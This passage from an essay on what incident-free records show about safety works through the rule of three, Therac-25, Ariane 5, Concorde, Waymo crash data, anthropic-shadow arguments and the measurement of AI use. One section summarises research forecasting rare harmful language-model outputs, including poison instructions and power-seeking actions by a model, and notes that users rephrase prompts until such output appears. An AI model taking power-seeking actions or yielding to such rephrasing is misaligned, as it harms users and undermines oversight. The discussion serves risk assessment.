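
Schäbe and Braband's first case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987. Eleven machines had entered service from 1982 on. Schäbe and Braband had no figures for how much the machines were used, so they assumed 20 machine-years up to January 1987, half of them before the first accident, with 20 patients a day on 250 days a year. On these assumptions, the service history on 2 June 1985, the day before the first accident, contained 10 accident-free machine-years, or 50,000 treatments.

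After 10 machine-years without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 accidents per machine-year, or 6 per 100,000 treatments. Six accidents occurred over the next 10 machine-years, a rate of 0.6 per machine-year, which is twice the bound. If the rate had been constant, the chance of all six falling in the second half would have been 1 in 64.

The rate may have risen because operators became faster at typing. One of the faults had been there all along but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The evidence for a rise depends on the assumed split of use, though. If only a quarter of the use came before June 1985, the bound on the earlier rate would be 0.6 and the later rate would be 0.4, so there would be no apparent rise to explain.

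The record would not have reassured a careful reader in 1985 anyway. At 0.3 accidents per machine-year, 11 machines would have more than three accidents a year. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Schäbe and Braband compare that with 50,000 hours, which they get by counting each treatment as an hour. This is generous, since counting eight-hour days would give 20,000.

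The other case is Ariane 4, a rocket that flew 116 times and failed three times. Schäbe and Braband assume that its inertial reference software, which tracked position and speed, worked on every flight, so the bound on the software's failure rate is 2.6% per flight. The record was shorter when the rocket's successor, Ariane 5, was designed, because Ariane 4 flew until 2003. The designers of Ariane 5 reused the whole subsystem and reduced the testing because it had worked before. The software crashed on Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, and the rocket was lost.

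To save computing time, the original programmers had left three variables without protection against values that were too large to convert. They believed that physics limited those values or left a wide margin, and on Ariane 4 they were right. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, so one of the values overflowed. The main and backup computers both crashed, which was also a linked failure, and the autopilot treated their diagnostic output as flight data. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, put that first version's probability of destroying the rocket at 100%. No number of clean Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the fault, because none of them produced a value large enough to overflow.

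Vendors replace AI models every few months, and each replacement changes the product. If the phone assistant's vendor changed the model every four months, last year's million sessions would include about 333,000 per version. The bound for the current version is then 9 incidents per million sessions, compared with 3 for the whole year's use. If the record includes only one incident in 20, the bounds rise to 180 for the current version and 60 for the year. Even this calculation requires the vendor to log the version with every session. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such logging for a self-driving car's safety monitor.

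Users change too, sometimes because the model has changed. Customers who discover that the assistant can now issue refunds will ask for them, and the old record contains no such requests.

### Carrying a record over to a replacement

If every fix were treated as creating a new product, nobody could accumulate much evidence about software that keeps improving. According to Bishop and colleagues, if a developer can convincingly show that a change did not make the system less safe, an assessor may count the old version's incident-free use as evidence for the new one. Any resulting error will overstate the risk. In practice, though, the assessor will be only fairly sure that the change did not reduce safety.

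Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much it helps to be fairly sure that a new context is no more dangerous than the old one. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now faces summer in the same city. Weather and traffic data put the share of adverse situations at 14% in winter and 9% in summer, which makes the assessor 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. For each season, she is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation out of 10,000. She wants to know whether it fails in at most one out of 1,000 in summer.

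After 200 clean situations in summer, she can be at least 84% confident. Adding 1,000 clean situations from winter raises this to 90%, which about 120 more clean situations in summer would also do. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot reduce her 10% doubt that summer is worse.

An earlier calculation by Zhao and colleagues gave a harsher result. Their car had driven 69 million miles without a death as version A, and the assessor was 80% confident that version B was safer. In the worst case, B still had to drive another 69 million miles. The assessor had an independent reason to think that A met its design target, but for B she had only the comparison with A, and her remaining 20% doubt allowed for B being much worse. Under other beliefs in the same study, enough driving by A made further testing of B unnecessary.

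Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count software updates and retraining as changes of context, but in their example the car stays the same and only the season changes. Believing that a new version of an AI model is no worse than the old one requires a different kind of support. A vendor can rerun old tests and replay old conversations, but the results are much weaker evidence about the tasks a more capable model will attract than about the tasks people used to bring. The record of parts of the product that stay the same, such as a rule that a person approves every payment, still applies after the update more readily than the model's record does.

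Bishop and colleagues also use the conservative forecast for possibly fault-free programs to pace a rollout. If an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, then after any clean period she can be at least 94% sure that five times as much further use will also be clean. They call this further use the confidence horizon. It grows with every clean month, but a growing fleet gets through it in less time. In their example, five vehicles operate for two years without an accident, then production adds ten a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If production instead starts at three a month and rises to ten a month after a year, the horizon stays above 15 months.

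The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how fast a vendor could release a new model. Suppose an assistant has a million sessions a month, and the vendor has good reason to be 90% sure that the new model would cause practically no incidents over the whole rollout. In the first month, the vendor gives the model 1% of sessions. After 10,000 clean sessions the horizon is 50,000, which allows 5% in the second month. The total of 60,000 clean sessions then allows 30% in the third month, and the model can take all the traffic in the fourth. A vendor that replaces its models every four months would have to start the next rollout as soon as this one ended.

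The schedule also assumes that the vendor would have noticed any incident, and its starting 90% must be based on something other than the clean sessions. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify much confidence that a complex system built on machine learning has no faults at all, so the example's standard is only "practically no incidents". They also say that for consumer cars the model would hold only between upgrades.

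### Records picked because they are clean

A company is more likely to advertise its safety record before its first accident than after it. This does limited harm if the count starts at the product's launch. Even a vendor that quotes the rule of three just before its first incident has only a 5% chance of quoting a bound below its true rate. Schäbe and Braband chose such a date for the Therac-25, 2 June 1985, the day before its first accident, which gave it the longest possible accident-free record.

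Restarting the count after an incident can be seriously misleading, because "No incidents in the last 300,000 sessions" may describe the best stretch of a bad year. If a product had ten incidents scattered at random over a year of a million sessions, there is about a 30% chance that the year includes a clean stretch of at least 300,000 sessions. The rule of three applied to that stretch gives an upper bound of 10 incidents per million sessions or lower, which is no higher than the actual rate for the year. Fixing the start date before looking at the record, or asking for all incidents since launch, avoids this problem.

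Operators that fail can disappear from the record. Suppose 20 robotaxi companies each plan to drive a million miles, with a true rate of one serious accident per million miles, and any company that has one shuts down. About seven will finish, all with clean records. Pooling their 7 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.43 accidents per million, less than half the true rate. A regulator who also included the companies that shut down would count about 13 accidents in about 13 million miles, which matches the true rate.

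Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, draws the same distinction with an example about diet. Someone looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found such people even if the diet were bad for the heart. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100 on the diet, it would be strong evidence, because he chose the group before anyone knew who would survive.

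### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

Some events would leave no one to record them, so the sample seems to consist of survivors by necessity. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history a misleading guide to the worst natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If an impact had prevented humans from evolving, no one would be here to find its crater. People can therefore find only those past disasters that were survivable. The paper lists artificial intelligence among the human-made threats to humanity's existence, but its analysis is mostly about nature.

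The simplest model by Ćirković and colleagues has one possible eruption, with a 50% chance of happening in a given period. If it happens, humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. People are around afterwards if there was no eruption (probability 0.5) or if they survived one (probability 0.05). Given that people are around, the chance that an eruption happened is 0.05 divided by 0.55, or 1 in 11. The original 50% probability is 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier, and for events certain to kill everyone, the researchers conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

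Thomas replies that they have answered the wrong question. Survivors of a world with a 50% eruption rate should expect to see few eruptions, but a person reading the rocks knows how many eruptions there were and wants to know the rate. Suppose the rocks show one eruption in 11 periods, and the candidate rates are 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

Among worlds that survive, a single eruption is about 4 times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the probability of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together, the two ratios favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The ratio is exactly the same for an ordinary coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, where the result doesn't affect anyone's survival.

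In Thomas's other argument, Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and studies the Earth's history. She could have found a dead planet but found a living one with few eruptions, so she should conclude that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, has read the same history. He could not have found a dead planet, but Thomas holds that this is irrelevant, because what Jack should believe depends on the evidence he has, not on the evidence he might have had.

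Thomas acknowledges that philosophers can still dispute his assumption that Jill should start by matching her expectations to the known chances. Some would have her start without knowing which person she is in the whole of history. Learning that she is Jill would then favour histories with fewer people, and so early extinction. Thomas finds it strange that ordinary reasoning about chances should require solving that puzzle first, and for most practical purposes he seems right.

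Some researchers who accept the anthropic shadow still use historical evidence to estimate risk. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the Earth's formation date to look for a bound on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that the shadow could not distort. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. According to Thomas, their method puts the average time between catastrophes at 2.5 billion years or more with 95% confidence, while the plain calculation from the age of the universe gives 4.5 billion.

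For catastrophes caused by AI, the shortness of the record matters far more than the anthropic shadow. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be slightly more than half. Most of the record also comes from models that their makers have since replaced.

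## How much use lies behind a clean record

Every upper bound in the last two sections is 3 divided by an amount of use. The choice of what counts as use can change which of two systems looks safer.

### What to count

A good unit of exposure is an occasion on which the failure could happen. For airliners that occasion is a flight, because most crashes happen close to the ground. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) breaks down the worst accidents of the 1990s by phase of flight. Takeoff, the first part of the climb, the final approach and landing accounted for 68% of those accidents, but they take up only 6% of the time in a 90-minute flight. Cruising accounted for 5% of the accidents and takes up 57% of the time. Boeing therefore reports accidents per million departures. It says accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight hours,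 passenger miles or the number of aeroplanes in service.

Suppose a short-haul jet makes one-hour trips and crashes once per million flights, while a long-haul jet makes ten-hour trips and crashes twice per million. The long-haul jet's crash rate is twice as high per flight but one-fifth as high per hour. Both rates are correct, but the long-haul jet's hourly rate is lower because each trip includes nine extra hours in which very little could have gone wrong.

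The right unit for measuring an AI system's use also depends on the failure. For dangerous medical advice, it is a conversation about health. For an agent that might delete someone's files, it is an action taken with permission to delete. For emotional dependency, it is probably one month of use by one person, since dependency doesn't develop in one session.

### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when an Air France flight crashed shortly after leaving Paris. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Newspapers wrote of the end of an extraordinary safety record, and the record was extraordinary when measured in years.

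Concorde's clean record covered few flights. Boeing's former safety chief put the total at fewer than 80,000. According to *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000), an article on the aviation site AirSafe, the world's Boeing 737s made more flights than that every ten days, and nobody would have called a month without a 737 crash remarkable.

Aviation's standard measure is hull losses, meaning aircraft damaged beyond repair, per million departures. Phillips (2000), in *Concord Crash Leads to Misleading Numbers on Aircraft Safety*, reported that Concorde's rate went overnight from zero to 11.64, the worst of any jetliner then flying. Boeing's summary the following year put the rate at 12.05, which for one loss implies about 83,000 departures.

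Just before the crash, the rule of three would have put the upper bound at 36 hull losses per million departures. The whole Western-built jet fleet had lost 661 aircraft in 378.6 million departures since 1959, or 1.75 per million, so Concorde's clean record was compatible with a rate 20 times the average. If Concorde had been as safe as the average jet, it would have had an 87% chance of a clean record over 83,000 departures. If it had been five times as dangerous, the chance would still have been 48%.

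The crash was weak evidence too. With one event in 83,000 departures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.3 to 67 per million departures, which includes the fleet average. At that average rate, the chance of at least one loss over the same number of flights would have been about 1 in 7.

Whether Concorde or the 737 looks safer also depends on the unit. By July 2000 the 737 had crashed 77 times and Concorde once, so the 737 looked far worse by total crashes or crashes per year. But even the worst version of the 737 had 1.25 hull losses per million departures, about a ninth of Concorde's rate.

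Phillips gave the same warning about another aircraft, the MD-11, which had five hull losses in fewer than a million departures. Here the numbers are less forgiving. Its rate of 6.54 per million implies about 765,000 departures, in which an average jet would have had 1.3 losses. Five or more would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. (Phillips picked out the MD-11 because its rate was so bad, which makes luck somewhat likelier than that, and several of the lost aircraft were carrying cargo.)

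Concorde's operators could have learned more from its tyre bursts than from its crashes, because bursts were more frequent. The aircraft had no hull losses before July 2000, but it had roughly one tyre burst for every 1,500 flights. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"*, a trade-press account of the French investigation, reports 57 tyre bursts on the runway since 1976 and six cases before the fatal crash in which a burst damaged a fuel tank. The fatal crash also began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, called the aircraft's in-service experience "particularly limited" and noted that some of its systems malfunctioned more often than those of other aircraft.

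Several aircraft have no hull losses in the 2026 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary*. The 747-8 is one, but it has made fewer than a million departures, so the upper bound on its loss rate is above 3 per million, about three times the fleet's rate since 1959. The 787 also shows zero, although an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. An international group had classed the crash as "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing went to press, so Boeing's rules left it out, and a more careful count of departures would not have corrected the zero.

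### Comparing two records

Two clean records cannot show that one system is safer than another, because the upper bounds on their incident rates differ only by the ratio of their exposures. If one system has had incidents and the other has had none, we can test whether their rates differ.

Suppose system A has run for 1 million hours without an incident, and system B has had five incidents in 20 million hours. If the two systems fail equally often, each of the five incidents could have fallen in any of the 21 million hours, so each had a 20 in 21 chance of falling in B's. The chance that all five did is

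(20/21)^5 = 0.78

If A and B failed at the same rate, this lopsided record would still occur more often than not. If they had also run for the same number of hours, the chance of this record would be (1/2)^5, or about 0.03, and A's clean record would be fairly good evidence that A fails less often.

The attraction of this test is that it needs no estimate of the failure rate. Taking the total of five as given removes the unknown rate from the calculation, and only the split of exposure remains. In general, if B has k incidents, the chance is B's share of the total exposure raised to the power k. The chance has to fall below 5% before A's zero counts as significant by the usual standard, and the number of incidents this takes grows quickly with the imbalance:

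| B's exposure compared with A's | Incidents B needs before A's zero is significant |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5 |
| 2 times | 8 |
| 5 times | 17 |
| 20 times | 62 |
| 100 times | 302 |

For the larger ratios, the answer is about three times the ratio. This is the rule of three again, since A's zero means little until A would have had about three incidents at B's rate.

By the same arithmetic, if A has no incidents and B has five incidents and 20 times A's exposure, the 95% upper bound on A's failure rate is 16 times B's. If their exposure is equal, the bound is 0.82 times B's.

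Three things can make the test look stronger than it is. An analyst who would have been just as interested in a clean record for B should double the probability, from 0.03 to 0.06. If one jailbreak caused all five of B's incidents, they count as one, and the equal-exposure figure rises from 0.03 to 0.5. The test must also use hours of effective exposure. If A and B have run equally long but A's incidents are a tenth as likely to reach the record, the chance that none of the five recorded incidents is A's is (10/11)^5, or 0.62.

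### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but no national rule requires them to report miles.

Waymo puts its rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone at 0.01 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That works out at about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. In three of its five areas the company has had none, and those zeros carry very different weight:

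| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10 | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 |

A fleet no better than human drivers would almost never match the Los Angeles record, but it would match Atlanta's about one time in seven. The upper bound on Waymo's serious crash rate in Atlanta is above the human rate. Having no serious crashes in Atlanta also doesn't show that Waymo drives better there than in San Francisco, where it has had two in 82.4 million miles. If the rates in the two cities were equal, there would be an 82% chance that both crashes happened in San Francisco.

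The zeros might also change, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a crash as unknown when it cannot get the report in time.

#### Like roads with like

Human drivers crash more on some roads than on others, so a fair benchmark has to cover the roads the robotaxi uses. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human crash figures because its cars did little or no driverless driving on them for most of the period. It also weights the human figures for each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

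To see what the weighting does, suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so the city's average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown and has 3 crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than the average driver. Human drivers with the same mix of roads would have 4.8, so the robotaxis crash 38% less often.

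The effect is large in Waymo's own figures. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars also have a higher rate in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but their rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars.

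The crash counts being compared also have to measure the same thing. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its own vehicles is in it, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look more than 1.7 times as dangerous.

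#### An outside check

Waymo did all of this analysis of its own cars, though the crash reports are public. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Companies must report scrapes too minor for a human driver to report to the police, so they read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

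Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a range by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

In San Francisco the outside figure is much less favourable than Waymo's own. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but the benchmark is probably also part of the reason. Teoh and colleagues used average rates for whole urban areas, while Waymo's cars did much of their driving in the dense centre of San Francisco. The cars still had a much lower crash rate than this benchmark, which may be too strict.

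The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the study. The driverless cars did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, so the results do not cover freeway driving. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Cyclists are as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one, but empty miles expose no passengers, so the rate of passenger injuries per mile with a passenger is close to twice the rate per mile driven. Empty miles do not improve Waymo's comparison for pedestrians, in which its cars have had 7 injury crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 93.

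#### Supervised miles

Robotaxi companies test with a human supervisor in the car before they remove the driver. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had another 25 police-reportable crashes while a human was supervising. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate for the supervised ones. Dividing all 89 crashes by the 50 million driverless miles would give 1.8 per million miles, but the driverless rate is 1.3.

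Adding the missing miles would not make supervised and unsupervised miles interchangeable. A supervisor who grabs the wheel prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused, so a clean supervised record reflects both the software and the supervisor. It shows little about how often the software alone would crash unless the company also reports how often supervisors had to step in and what would have happened if they had not.

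Teoh and colleagues had to leave every other company, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, out of their rates because those companies release little or no mileage data. A year without a serious crash at Tesla or Zoox could therefore mean that the company's cars are safe or that they were hardly driven. Ten crashes would be just as hard to interpret without the mileage.

### Counting the use of chatbots and agents

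The published usage figures for general-purpose AI are much cruder than Waymo's mileage. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

Weekly and monthly user counts are not directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user every month but as a weekly user in only about one week out of four. Google's billion monthly users could therefore mean anywhere from about 230 million to a billion weekly users. Both counts also include each person once, whether they ask for a recipe or leave five agents running all night, so neither measures how many chances to fail there were.

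Tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, come closer to measuring work, but they can mislead more. Suppose a chat assistant handles a million sessions of 1,000 tokens each and causes 5 incidents, while an agent handles 100,000 sessions of 50,000 tokens each and causes 2. The agent has four times as many incidents per session (20 per million against 5) but less than a twelfth as many per token. A vendor could double its token count by having the model think longer before each answer, which would halve its incidents per token without making any user safer.

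Agent-hours are a similarly flawed measure of exposure, because a newer model may take ten times as many actions in an hour as an older one. If the danger lies in the actions, an hour with the newer model is ten times the exposure. Converting between these units requires figures that developers have but rarely publish, such as sessions per user, tokens per session and actions per hour.

For some harms, no usage figure exists. Abraham and colleagues could use California's records of autonomous miles for cars, but they had no similar records for deepfakes. Instead, they counted the stars that users had given to eight leading deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved the value of each star every two years. A star is a bookmark that shows interest in a tool, but someone who leaves one may never make a deepfake, and a fraudster may make thousands without leaving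 any.

### An index built for insurers

To price AI risk, insurers need a measure of harm per unit of use, like deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build a substitute from public data for 2023 to 2025. They examined only whether incidents were growing faster or slower than use, without estimating an absolute failure rate.

Their incident index averages four series: incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Their usage index averages five: ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed across the industry, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts double to balance the consumer figures. They divided each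 series by its 2023 value, which removes the units and leaves only growth.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. The team recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, then each pair, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

Leaving out a series shows whether one source drives the result, but it cannot reveal a bias that several sources share. Dividing recorded incidents by use gives the failure rate multiplied by the probability that a failure is recorded. If incidents became five times less likely to reach a newspaper or a court, the result would be the same 80% fall with no improvement in the technology.

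As AI becomes routine, a single failure is less newsworthy, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting in their main public source outweighs the extra attention AI receives. The company disclosures have the opposite problem, because a developer that spends more on catching abuse will catch more of it. The disclosures also mix harm that happened with harm that the company prevented.

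The ratio rose only in the version that left out the incident database and the lawsuits and counted company disclosures alone. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 allow a cleaner comparison. Its moderation actions and abuse reports grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. Still, the fall is far smaller than the 91% they get by dividing the incident database's count by spending on models, which grew 25-fold.

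The usage index is also uncertain. It grows 15-fold without Gemini's users and 34-fold without ChatGPT's. It mostly tracks consumers, but the insurers care most about companies that deploy agents. Those companies have good reason not to disclose their failures. Trout and colleagues call their result directional rather than definitive. The result is decent evidence that reported trouble has grown more slowly than use, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

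### From a thousand prompts to a billion

Before release, a model is used only in tests. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a test of 5,000 prompts has a 99.5% chance of finding no dangerous answers. A billion prompts from users would produce about 1,000. More than a billion people use AI products every week, so it does not take long for users to send a billion prompts.

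After 1,000 clean prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 3 million failures in a billion uses. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999,999 times and instructions for a poison once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful reply, a tester can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the reply, even when the reply is far too unlikely to appear in any sample.

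A thousand prompts then yield a thousand probabilities instead of a thousand zeros. A few will be much higher than the rest, and these matter most because the worst prompts cause most of the failures in a large deployment. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels, describes how the highest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities follow such a pattern. They fit a straight line to the top test values on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

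In their model, the natural logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose it is −20 for the worst of 100 prompts and −14 for the worst of 1,000, a factor of 0.7. Extending the pattern gives:

| Prompts | Logarithm of the worst prompt's probability | Chance that the worst prompt produces the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
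| 100 | −20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | −9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 million | −4.8 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 billion | −1.6 | 1 in 5 |

Every prompt in the test looked safe, and a tester who sampled one reply to each would almost certainly have reported a clean run. Yet on these made-up numbers, a billion prompts would produce about 70 harmful replies. That forecast is far more useful than "at most 3 million", and it remains useful if the fit is somewhat off. With a factor of 0.75 instead of 0.7, the forecast is about 27, and with 0.65 it is about 160.

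Jones and colleagues tested the method by forecasting from small sets of prompts and checking the forecasts against much larger sets. The behaviours they forecast included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions by the model. The forecasts held up across as much as a thousandfold increase in prompts. But going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and no developer can run a billion prompts before release to check whether the forecasts still hold.

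The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. People who want instructions for a poison rephrase their prompts until something works, so they reach the worst prompts much sooner than the line predicts. The line also doesn't reflect kinds of prompts that no tester thought of, just as Ariane 4's flights never produced the value that brought down Ariane 5.

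## Whether an incident would have been noticed

A car crash leaves visible damage and often a police report, so we can largely interpret Waymo's zero incident counts from its mileage. An AI agent that copies a stranger's customer database leaves neither. For failures like that, a clean record over a large amount of use is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an incident.

### Why the count cannot separate the two

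If λ is the failure rate, N the exposure and r the recording probability, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λNr). For a given exposure, this chance depends only on the product of the failure rate and the recording probability. Suppose a careless vendor's assistant causes 100 incidents per million sessions and the vendor records one in a thousand of them. A careful vendor's assistant causes one incident per 10 million sessions and the vendor records every one. Both vendors record an average of one incident per 10 million sessions. After 10 million sessions, each has a 37% chance of a clean record, although the careless vendor's assistant has caused about 1,000 incidents and the careful vendor's about one.

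More use would not help tell the two vendors apart. After a billion sessions, both records would have about 100 entries, which is enough to estimate the product to within about 20% but not to separate its two factors. Statisticians call such a pair of unknowns non-identifiable.

For a clean record, the rule of three caps the product λr at 3/N, so the cap on the failure rate itself is

λ ≤ 3 / (N × r)

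Calculating that cap requires a value for r from another source, such as the one Stoner and colleagues used for tuberculosis, and there is no cap if r could be zero.

Even a modest doubt about r limits what a clean record can show. Suppose a buyer thinks an assistant is equally likely to be unsafe, causing one incident per 10,000 sessions, or to practically never fail. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor's monitoring doesn't work at all. A long clean record can almost rule out that the assistant is unsafe if the monitoring works, but it is no evidence of safety if the monitoring doesn't. Her probability that the assistant is unsafe therefore never drops below 9%, however many clean sessions the vendor adds. To lower it further, she would need a test of the monitoring.

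### A hundred million sessions against two million

Vendor A's assistant has run 100 million sessions and vendor B's has run 2 million. Neither has a recorded incident. An incident would have a 1% chance of being recorded at vendor A and an 80% chance at vendor B.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million | 2 million |
| Recording probability | 1% | 80% |
| Effective exposure | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
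| 95% upper bound if every incident were recorded | 0.03 per million | 1.5 per million |
| 95% upper bound from effective exposure | 3.0 per million | 1.9 per million |

B's zero is better evidence than A's because B has more effective exposure, even though A has 50 times as many sessions. That doesn't mean B's assistant fails less often. A's record would be as strong as B's if A recorded 1.6% of its incidents. Raising A's recording probability from 1% to 2% would tighten A's bound as much as another 100 million sessions would.

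A single recording probability can also hide large differences between types of incident. Suppose A's record includes 40% of incidents in which the assistant locks a customer out of an account, because customers call about those, but only 0.1% of incidents in which it shows one customer's details to another. The effective exposure is 40 million sessions for lockouts and 100,000 for leaks, so the upper bounds are 0.075 and 30 per million sessions, a 400-fold difference. A vendor that quotes one figure for all incidents usually quotes something close to the figure for the types most likely to be recorded.

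### When detection is uncertain

Few vendors could defend a single figure like 1%. They might defend a range, which would make the bound a range too. If A's recording probability is between 0.5% and 5%, its bound is between 6.0 and 0.6 incidents per million sessions. If B's is between 60% and 95%, its bound is between 2.5 and 1.6. These bounds overlap, so a buyer can no longer tell which vendor's record of zero incidents is stronger evidence.

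A report that gives only one figure should use the one from the low end of the range, 6.0 for A and 2.5 for B, because it holds wherever in the range the true value lies. Giving the figures from both ends is better. A's two figures differ tenfold, so A should spend its money on finding out how much it misses. B has little to gain from that and needs more use.

Using the middle of the range for A's recording probability understates the chance of a clean record. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. At a failure rate of 3 per million, A should have 0.3 recorded incidents at the lower probability and 5.7 at the higher one. The chance of a clean record is then 74% or 0.3%, which averages 37%, compared with 5% in the calculation that used 1%. The failure rate has to reach 23 per million before the average chance drops to 5%, and almost all of that 5%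 comes from the case where the recording probability is 0.1%.

### Freedom from disease

Animal health authorities have dealt with this problem for decades because buyers of exported cattle and sheep want to know whether the animals are infected. A country that never tests its herds will have no cases to report, so authorities ask what its surveillance would have found if the disease had been present.

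*Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a European Food Safety Authority opinion on the sheep and goat disease scrapie, accepts that nobody can prove a country free of it. Scrapie has a long incubation period, there is no test for live animals, and susceptibility varies with an animal's genes. Since 2013, EU rules have classed countries as having "negligible risk" rather than as free of the disease. According to the opinion, how confident a country can be depends on how many animals it samples, how accurate the test is, and the design prevalence, which is the level of infection the surveillance is meant to detect. No country can rule out one sick sheep in a million, but it can estimate how likely it would have been to find a case if one herd in 500 were infected.

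The likelihood that an incident would have been noticed is called surveillance sensitivity. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a paper on a fatal disease of deer, defines it as the average probability of detecting at least one infected animal if the disease is present at or above a stated level.

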